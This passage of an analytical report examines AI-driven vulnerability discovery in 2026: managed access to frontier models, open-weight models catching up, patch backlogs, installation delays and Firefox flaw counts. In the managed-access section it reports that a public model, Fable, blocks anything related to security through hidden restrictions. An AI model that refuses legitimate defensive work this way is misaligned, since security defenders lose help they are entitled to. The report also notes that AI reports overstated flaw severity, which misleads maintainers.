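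Which estimate is right matters a great deal, because Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In Anthropic's tests on the Chrome engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but NIST's estimate is consistent with these results, at least for this kind of task. Longer attacks seem to be harder for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test.

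If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, that buffer lasted less than five months, from 7 April to the end of August. Most people had expected longer. In April, Lyptus Research estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. In the same article, published the month before GLM-5.3 came out, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said "nothing open-weight is close to" Mythos's ability to generate exploits.

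### Managed access in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and shared it only through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public.

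OpenAI chose wider access with several tiers. Defenders who qualify for its trusted-access programme can use models that refuse fewer cyber requests than the public versions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with GPT-5.4-Cyber and in June made its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. Z.ai managed access for a much shorter period. It let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 and withheld the weights from everyone else for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but many organisations would need longer just to install the fixes.

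The case for managed access is that AI currently helps more with finding flaws than with fixing them. Developers have to test a patch before releasing it, and the organisations that use the software often test it again, because a faulty patch can bring down a working system. If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, attackers can start exploiting the flaws they find while defenders are still testing patches. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with their head start.

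In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that withholding a model from attackers is not enough, and that AI tools must also reach organisations that would not obtain them unaided. Both steps serve a strategy they had earlier named "differential access", which shapes access to AI so that defenders gain as large an advantage over attackers as possible. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with cloud and security providers, which can protect many customers at once, and with services such as water and electricity, whose failure would do the most harm. Somebody would then have to turn the model into a tool that a water utility can safely run, and send engineers to install it.

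Glasswing did little of this directly, because its first partners were mostly large American firms. A hospital benefits when Apple fixes its own software, but Apple won't examine the hospital's twenty-year-old booking system. If the hospital qualified for neither company's programme, GLM-5.3 may well have been the first model of this class that it could use freely for security work. Attackers got the model on the same day, so in that case the hospital had no head start in securing its booking system.

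Managed access has drawbacks even for people who never face an attack. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that it delays the benefits of new models, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. Safeguards on the public versions can also hinder defenders. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain in the security company Hacktron's *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that Fable blocks anything related to security. They find hidden restrictions worse, because a model stops working for some purpose and users can't tell why.

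Foreign users can lose access altogether. In June the American government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, as reported in South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). The government later lifted its order, but a foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 for its defences would have had good reason to switch to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

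A July commentary in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on securing systems for a world in which everyone has such a model. Toner would accept most of this. But securing systems takes time, and keeping the models from bad actors for a few months gives defenders some of that time. The stronger objection to managed access is that many of the organisations most at risk cannot use those months to secure their systems.

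It is too early to know how much harm followed the end of the Mythos buffer. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures in October led people to speak of a "Black October". But disclosures also rise when defenders search harder, and Lambert's best guess was that patching had accelerated.

### What a plateau changes

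A plateau would not necessarily lengthen the buffer for existing capabilities. Chips would still get cheaper, training methods would still improve, and open-weight developers could keep approaching the stalled frontier. At the 2026 pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag equals slightly less than five points, and open-weight developers who kept up that pace would close the gap four months into the plateau. Pilz and colleagues likewise conclude that under what they call a performance ceiling, access keeps widening while the leaders slowly lose their lead.

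The buffer would grow only if the cause of the plateau also held back the followers. An international agreement that covered open-weight developers could do this, and so could a funding shortage that made companies less willing to give models away.

The main benefit of a plateau is that new threats arrive less often. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears at the frontier every six months, attackers get each one five months later, and defenders need twelve months to protect against it. Each capability leaves people exposed for seven months, and since the next exposure begins before the last one ends, they are never fully protected. If the frontier stops just after one of these capabilities appears, people are still exposed to it from month five to month twelve. After that they are protected against all of them, at least until progress resumes.

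However, defenders may work more slowly in a plateau. If progress had continued, selected defenders would have had a better model from month six, while attackers were still using the previous one. Without that model, the work might take fourteen months rather than twelve, and the final exposure would last nine months instead of seven. The delay is still worth accepting if the plateau is long enough for defenders to finish. In a six-month plateau, they would go without the better model and still be exposed when the plateau ended.

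Some threats would keep arriving, because attackers can get more out of the models they already have. In Lyptus Research's tests, the length of cyber task that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text. Dennison found that, in Semgrep's tests, the software that directs a model to the parts of a program worth attacking made more difference than the choice of model.

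Even after attackers had equally good models, large AI companies would still own far more computing power, so they could run many more copies in defence, as Pilz and colleagues point out. But an attack may need very little computing power. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The companies also have no obvious reason to use their computing power to protect a water utility, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pay them to do it.

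Managed access would matter less as a plateau went on. Once an open-weight model matched the restricted ones, the restrictions would stop few attackers but still inconvenience defenders, so developers would have reason to relax them. Defences that rely on having a better model than the attacker would also weaken, but installed patches would keep working, so the speed of patching matters more in a plateau than the quality of the defenders' models.

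## Finding, fixing and installing: AI and the backlog of software flaws

AI systems can already find and patch some software flaws without human help. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built automated systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

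The contest left out the steps that make patching slow, such as persuading a program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, to accept a patch, or persuading a hospital to install it. Outside a contest, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it is real and report it to the maintainers, who write a patch and release it in a new version. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install that version. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps, so known but unpatched flaws are piling up.

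### What AI has sped up

On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic also gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to search their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on that programme, reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

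A model's finding is unconfirmed until someone reproduces the flaw. AI can do part of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent, since renamed Codex Security, that tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment. But Anthropic still relies on six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws that its models find in open-source software, judge how serious they are and write the reports. By October the firms had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings, and Anthropic said human capacity was the bottleneck.

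Reporting a flaw has become very easy, which at first made things worse for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because worthless AI-generated ones were flooding in. The reports have since become much better. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet, called the AI reports of early 2025 "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports that came with a working attack, because an engineer can check those immediately.

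Good reports still take time to deal with, and there are now many more of them. OpenSSL's security team used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

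AI can also draft patches, as the DARPA contest showed, and Aardvark drafts them for the flaws it finds. Someone who knows the program still has to check that the patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so the typical wait is longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

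A project's own habits mostly determine when it releases a finished patch. Maintainers often save up several fixes for one new version, which is risky if someone else may find the same flaws in the meantime. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, will release new versions more often because several researchers have independently found flaws that AI tools had already found. Projects can close this part of the defence gap without a better model.

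### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic publishes the results of its open-source work on a dashboard. It also keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and adds the details later. The table combines the two. Its May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), its September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and most of its November figures from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

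| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,298 (ledger) | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has found, before anyone has reviewed it. "Patched" means that maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

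The number of candidates rose by about 3,000 over the summer and then by almost 12,000 in the eight weeks to November. Maintainers patched three or four flaws a day throughout. The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. If Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws and patching continued at its average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic does not hear about every patch and some reports describe bugs that nobody needs to fix.

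On these numbers, a two-year plateau would be long enough to patch about half of the reported flaws if no new reports arrived. But new reports would keep arriving, because existing models already produce more than people can check.

### Whether Glasswing has failed

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, thinks the results look like "a staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compares the 37,966 candidates with the 217 findings (0.6 percent) that the ledger marks as fixed. He also argues that repair has almost stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

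The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date, and its count rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15. Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. Developers usually publish a catalogue entry and a patch together, though an entry doesn't prove that a patch exists. Garrity noticed the mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger in September and took it as a sign of careless record-keeping. Alternatively, the ledger may mark a flaw as fixed only some weeks after the patch, once the flaw's details can safely become public. Anthropic has not explained the difference and had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine (2026) when the magazine covered Garrity's analysis.

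The comparison with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who never heard about most of them. They had patched 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported, which is twice the share in May but still low.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and they had too few people for the work. The first reason was reasonable then but is much weaker now, because by 2 November maintainers had had more than five months to fix every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by then, they would cover only 39 percent of those flaws. Unannounced fixes could account for some of the rest, and some reports may have been wrong, since Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without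 outside checks, at their request. The shortage of people is harder to dispute, and Garrity doesn't dispute it. He complains that Anthropic promised to help maintainers but has given them more work instead.

Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger listed two in September and, by his count, either 1,654 or 1,670 in November. He thought the increase confirmed his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The increase therefore shows a different failing: Anthropic had been counting bugs twice, and in some cases reporting them twice. The 37,966 candidates probably include many repeats too. Garrity had better evidence for his warning in the 18 flaws he found that maintainers had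 patched before Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real also needs careful interpretation, because a real finding can still be useless to a maintainer. The figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, for example because an attacker could never reach the faulty code.

This seems to have happened at curl. In October Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-generated reports to maintainers who sign up, without a human checking them first. Curl received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, Stenberg had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet decided on nine. He had rejected about three-quarters of those he had judged.

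An earlier test of the scanner went far better. Professional security testers assessed 97 of its findings in 48 projects and judged only one invalid, though another 11 were duplicates. All 97 were supposedly of high or critical severity, whereas the reports curl received may have varied more. Curl is also a mature program that many researchers have already searched, so it may have few serious flaws left. And its maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability in curl, while an outside tester can confirm that a bug exists without knowing whether it matters. Anthropic concedes that the scanner can misunderstand a project's security assumptions or overstate how serious a flaw is. As of September, among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent.

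Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a reason to doubt the danger. This is a fair objection to the most alarming claims about Mythos Preview. But a programme that succeeded in getting flaws patched before anyone attacked would also produce a low number. These figures cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of the 442 flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

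Glasswing has so far been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed, at least in open-source software. VulnCheck understates how much maintainers have fixed, but its central criticism is right.

### Firms that fix their own code

Companies patch much faster when the code is their own. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since its launch. That is about 100 a day, compared with three or four a day for the open-source flaws in Glasswing. A firm that finds a flaw in its own program can have an employee fix it the same day, without writing a report for strangers or waiting for a volunteer to have time.

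The two rates are not quite comparable. Anthropic was promoting a product, and it didn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many others its customers had found but not fixed. A flaw in one firm's internal software usually affects fewer people than a flaw in a program such as OpenSSL.

Microsoft's record is better evidence, because its patches are public and its software is widely used. It was releasing about 100 fixes a month in late 2025, but released over 630 in July 2026 (The Stack, 2026), 974 in September and more than 1,400 in October. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the November release contained 1,093, which brought the year's total above 5,100. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them. A company with enough engineers can therefore release about ten times as many patches a month as it did a year earlier. The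 counts don't measure what share of its flaws Microsoft has fixed, though, because they partly depend on how many there were to find.

Much of the repair backlog could therefore shrink during a plateau without better models. The same generation of AI has helped Microsoft fix flaws at a record rate but left open-source maintainers with a growing queue. The main reasons for the difference are staff, money and control over the code, which a plateau would not give to volunteers.

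### How long patches take to install

Microsoft's customers are safer only once they have installed the fixes. Tuskira, a security company, estimates that a typical large organisation installs the patch for an open-source flaw three to five months after the flaw is privately reported, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Tuskira calls this a structural estimate, which presumably means that it added up the usual delays at each step rather than timing real installations. The company also sells tools for deciding what to patch first, so it has a reason to stress the delay.

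After maintainers release a patch, public databases have to list the flaw, and organisations' scanning tools need updates to recognise it. Each organisation then tests the patch, which commonly takes two to six weeks, and longer for encryption software or programs built into equipment. Testing is needed because a patch that makes a program check its input more strictly, for example, may cause a hospital's system to reject prescriptions it used to accept.

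A hospital may not know that it uses the flawed program, because developers build programs out of other programs. One flaw in ImageMagick, which converts and edits images, can affect eighteen or more packages that contain it, and each needs its own update.

"Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders" (2025), by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. Some of these organisations have sensibly bet that attackers would not bother with them. Suppose that breaking into a small clinic costs a criminal $20,000 in skilled labour and brings in $10,000 in ransom on average. A rational criminal would not try it. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes profitable even though nothing about the clinic has changed.

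Murphy and Stone add that AI will let attackers exploit flaws sooner after they become known. Patching as quickly as the best-defended companies do today would then not be enough for the clinic. Their paper is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure attacks. In September there was still little sign of the surge they expect. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro wrote in a blog post, reported by CyberScoop, that AI was finding more and more flaws but that he had not "yet" seen a corresponding rise in active attacks.

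Patches can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. This used to take considerable skill and time. In June the Atlantic Council reported that Anthropic's security team had used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. If an organisation needs two weeks to test a patch, an attacker with a similar model could be ready long before then. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build attacks from public hints about a flaw, so keeping the full details secret while maintainers prepare a patch is less useful.

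Fast patching could have prevented some, but not all, of the attacks on flaws that became public in October 2026. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the makers of the media server Plex had patched four flaws in early August, yet attackers were using them in October to install malicious software on servers. Users had had over two months to install the patch. It also reports that the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, patched two critical flaws on 21 October, four days after Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them. No organisation could have installed a patch in time to stop that first attempt, but prompt patching could still have prevented later ones, including a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls.

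Hacktron also found that frontier models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target in hours, but the open-weight models it tested could not. For now, this gives organisations a little longer to patch such flaws, at least against attackers who can't get help from a frontier model.

Organisations do not have to install every fix at the same speed. Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November were on the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. When CISA added a flaw in OpenSSH to the list on 9 November, it gave federal agencies three days to patch. An organisation could narrow the work further. In an example from Tuskira, an organisation runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when a critical flaw appears. Only some copies use the faulty feature, and fewer still are reachable from the internet without other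 protection, so three need emergency action and the rest can wait.

This advice is sensible for organisations that know what software they run, but trailing-edge organisations often don't. The CISA list also includes a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Installing every update immediately carries a risk too, because the first organisations to install a malicious update are the first to be harmed. The Atlantic Council describes criminals sending out malicious code as ordinary updates after attacks on the accounts and systems that maintainers use to publish software.

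A plateau would give slow organisations more time, but only to install patches that already exist or arrive early enough. An organisation that takes five months to install a patch could, by the end of a one-year plateau, have installed every patch released in the first seven months. Each flaw would still leave it exposed for five months to attackers using existing models. It needs better testing and more staff to shorten that delay, and it could start on both today.

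### Attempts to add repair capacity

Since the spring of 2026, governments and companies have started several projects to help open-source maintainers with the backlog. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies to help maintainers assess and fix reported flaws. If the money were split equally among the 680 projects that Anthropic alone had sent reports to by November, each would get about $18,000, enough to pay a professional programmer for perhaps a month or two.

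In July the American government launched Gold Eagle, which it described as a coordinated system for receiving reports of flaws and getting the flaws patched. It should lead to a clearinghouse for open-source software and critical infrastructure, run with CISA, the Treasury, the defence department and private companies. The clearinghouse could spare maintainers some duplicate reports, but someone would still have to write and test the patches.

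The Linux Foundation's Akrites, announced at the end of June, addresses both problems. It plans to collect findings from many companies in one place and set up a shared team to help maintainers fix the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its partners. If it works, a maintainer who now gets the same report from five researchers would get it once, possibly with an offer of help.

Other projects are designed around the needs of large customers. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, whose early adopters include JPMorganChase and Visa. A bank that finds a flaw in an open-source program can ask Red Hat to patch the exact version it runs, so it needn't move to a newer version and test everything again. This could make installation much faster. But the most tailored service requires customers to have access to a model such as Mythos and bring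 their own vulnerability reports, which rules out most trailing-edge organisations. IBM offers a more basic service free to over 185 research universities and 100 non-profit organisations and think tanks.

Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, patches flaws privately and gives its members repaired versions before the flaws become public. Members are safer in the meantime, but everyone else has to wait for the maintainers' own release, which may come no sooner than before.

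Few results are available yet. In early July Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42 percent of them of high or critical severity. "Processed" could mean anything from sorting a report to releasing a patch, and Chainguard sells the repaired software. Two other coalitions, one for financial firms and one led by the chipmaker Nvidia, began that summer.

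Anthropic's dashboard offers a rough independent check on whether maintainers are getting more help, although it covers only flaws found by Claude. Its count of patches did not grow clearly faster in the autumn than earlier in the year. New teams need time to become useful, so it is too early to count this against them. The OSS Scanner is unlikely to reduce the backlog where it is worst. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

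## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Extra maintainers can finish fixing flaws only if the flaws eventually run out. In April 2026, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that AI would let defenders find them all. A program of fixed length can contain only so many mistakes, but Firefox keeps changing, and developers can fix only the flaws that somebody can find. If AI capability plateaued, developers could clear the flaws that existing models can find, as long as they fixed them faster than new code added more.

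### Firefox since February

Early in 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find security flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed 22 of them in Firefox 148. A later search with Mythos Preview found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The first round of fixes had therefore left at least twelve times as many flaws for the next model to find.

The better model was only part of the reason. Anthropic's first reports came from two weeks of work, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that the company's engineers soon found dozens more flaws. They also built a harness, software that runs the model on one file after another and requires a test that proves each suspected flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the harness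 much of the credit, alongside the better models. Opus 4.6 could therefore probably have found some of the 271 flaws.

If the supply of flaws were running out, later counts should fall. The table combines Mozilla's monthly totals with its lists for individual releases. The 2025 average comes from Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), the July count from a Mozilla advisory (2026), and the last two rows from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* and Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026).

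| Period or release | Security fixes | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 | Individual flaws |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | Individual flaws |
| April 2026 | 423 | Individual flaws |
| Firefox 153 (21 July) | 63 | Entries, three of which group an unstated number of flaws |
| Firefox 159 (27 October) | 167 | Individual flaws |
| Firefox 160 (10 November) | Over 100 | Individual flaws |

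The summer figure is not comparable with the others. Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found, so its list for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. By October, Mozilla was listing every flaw separately, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026).

The autumn releases can be roughly compared with April. Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September, so Firefox 159 and 160 cover about four weeks. Together they fixed more than 267 flaws. That may be fewer than in April, but it is over twelve times the monthly average for 2025, so there were still flaws to find.

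The counts can't show whether the supply of flaws was running out, because the search tools kept improving. In early November OpenAI announced that its new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead noted that several generations of AI models had already searched the browser, in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

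Results on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, show a similar jump between models. GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks on 948 kernel flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built them on 166 with the same testing system, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber to Detect and Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

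A fairer test of whether the supply of flaws is running out would be to run Mythos Preview on the current version of Firefox, with the harness and effort that Mozilla used in April. If it found 20 flaws rather than 271, few of the flaws that this model can find would be left. No such result seems to be public.

Mozilla bases its case for eventual success on the kinds of flaw that AI finds. Its engineers had seen no kind that human experts can find but Mythos Preview can't, and no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They therefore doubt that future models will reveal entirely new kinds. They may be right, and GPT-6 Cyber may have found only familiar kinds, but many flaws of those kinds could still remain. Mozilla conceded in May that it had not found them all.

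### Sparse or dense

In 2014 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing 40 flaws makes a program much harder to attack if it has 50, but makes almost no difference if it has 50,000.

Eric Rescorla had already argued for something close to the dense view in "Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?" (2005). He examined how often people reported flaws in several operating systems and found little evidence that the rate fell as the systems aged. He also thought attackers were unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw. Publishing a flaw with its patch could then do more harm than good, because attackers would learn of a flaw they would probably have missed, and many users would be slow to install the patch.

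Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in "Milk or Wine" (2006), which asks whether software gets better or worse with age. They traced the flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and found that 62 percent were already in the first version they studied. People reported fewer of these old flaws over time, so the old code was running out of findable flaws. The decline was slow, though, and half of the old flaws went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

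Both studies could count only the flaws people found with the tools of their time. A new tool can reveal many more in a program that seemed clean. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* compares AI with the early days of fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something crashes. Mozilla expected widely used software to contain a "substantial backlog" of flaws that people could now find with AI.

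The October release of Firefox allows a rough version of Ozment and Schechter's test. Mozilla maintains older versions of the browser, which get security fixes but few other changes. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports 145 fixes for the line based on version 153, from July 2026, and 80 for the line based on version 115, from 2023. If all of these are among the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, about half of the 167 were at least three years old, and no more than 22 came from code written since July. The share of old flaws could be higher, since Mozilla may not carry every minor fix back to old versions.

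This supports Mozilla's view. Most of the work in that release was on an old stock of flaws, and once developers remove a flaw from old code, it normally doesn't return. However, this evidence comes from only one release, and people have had less time to search the newest code.

Rescorla's point about rediscovery is weaker now than in 2005, because people who use the same AI tools often find the same flaws. This makes fixing a flaw more valuable.

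### When both sides search harder

In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. They concluded that for software flaws, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same probability p of finding any one of them. If their searches are independent, the attacker finds on average

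100 × p × (1 − p)

flaws that the defender has missed. When p is 10 percent, that is nine flaws. At 50 percent it rises to 25, because the attacker finds many more and the defender still misses half. At 90 percent it is back to nine, and at 99 percent it is about one.

One flaw can be enough for an attacker, so defenders have to find nearly all of them. Even when p is 99 percent, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one flaw that the defender missed. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. Layered defences reduce the risk for Firefox, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take control of a computer.

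In these terms, Mozilla believes that Firefox is past the peak, where more searching helps the defender. A plateau would be dangerous for a program still near the peak, because its defenders would get no better model and could only get past the peak by searching more thoroughly with the models they had. The example leaves out one advantage they would have. If both sides used the same model, their findings would overlap more than those of independent searches, which would favour a defender who searched first.

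The example also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

### A pool that refills

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens when repair is slow. Each computer system has a pool of U undiscovered flaws and a backlog of B flaws that somebody has found but nobody has fixed. In simpler notation than Faghani's, the two change as follows:

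dU/dt = n − h − sU

dB/dt = vsU − repairs

Here n is the number of flaws that new code adds each month, and h is the number that developers remove without finding them, for example by retiring old code. People find a share s of the pool each month, and AI raises that share. Only a fraction v of the findings need fixing, and repairs cannot exceed the maintainers' capacity, R.

When a better model raises s, findings surge and the backlog may grow. The surge also shrinks the pool, so discovery slows until it only matches the rate at which the pool refills. With constant rates, this happens when sU equals n − h. From then on, the maintainers' monthly workload is v(n − h), and they can keep up if this is less than R.

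The long-run workload does not depend on the share s. A model that finds flaws twice as fast leaves half as many undiscovered, but it does not permanently double the work. Faghani likewise distinguishes a temporary shock, as AI works through a large stock of existing flaws, from a lasting minimum set by new code.

Under steady progress, better models can start a new surge before maintainers have dealt with the last one. A plateau would stop these surges, though better harnesses could still cause smaller ones. Even then, maintainers would not catch up on a project whose new code adds flaws faster than they can fix them. AI could make that situation more common, because developers who use it write much more code. Mozilla warned in a footnote that AI-written code may also become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding flaws could then grow faster than the search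 tools improve.

Developers can reduce the workload by raising h. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, the isolated environment in which web pages run, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla then made those objects unchangeable by default, which blocked a whole family of attacks, including any that nobody had thought of yet. Mythos Preview tried the same route many times and failed.

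Faghani also models how faster attackers gain from slow repair. If defenders take 30 days to fix a flaw after its discovery and attackers take 20 to build a reliable attack, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attackers four times as fast, the exposure lasts 25 days.

The paper's simulations are less useful. Faghani claims in the abstract that, in networks with a few highly connected systems, isolating systems from one another can limit an attack's spread better than faster repair, but the reported results for such a network show the opposite. With AI making discovery eight times as fast, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60 percent gave 0.83. The simulation is synthetic, as Faghani acknowledges, so neither result reveals much about real networks.

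### Attackers who attract more attackers

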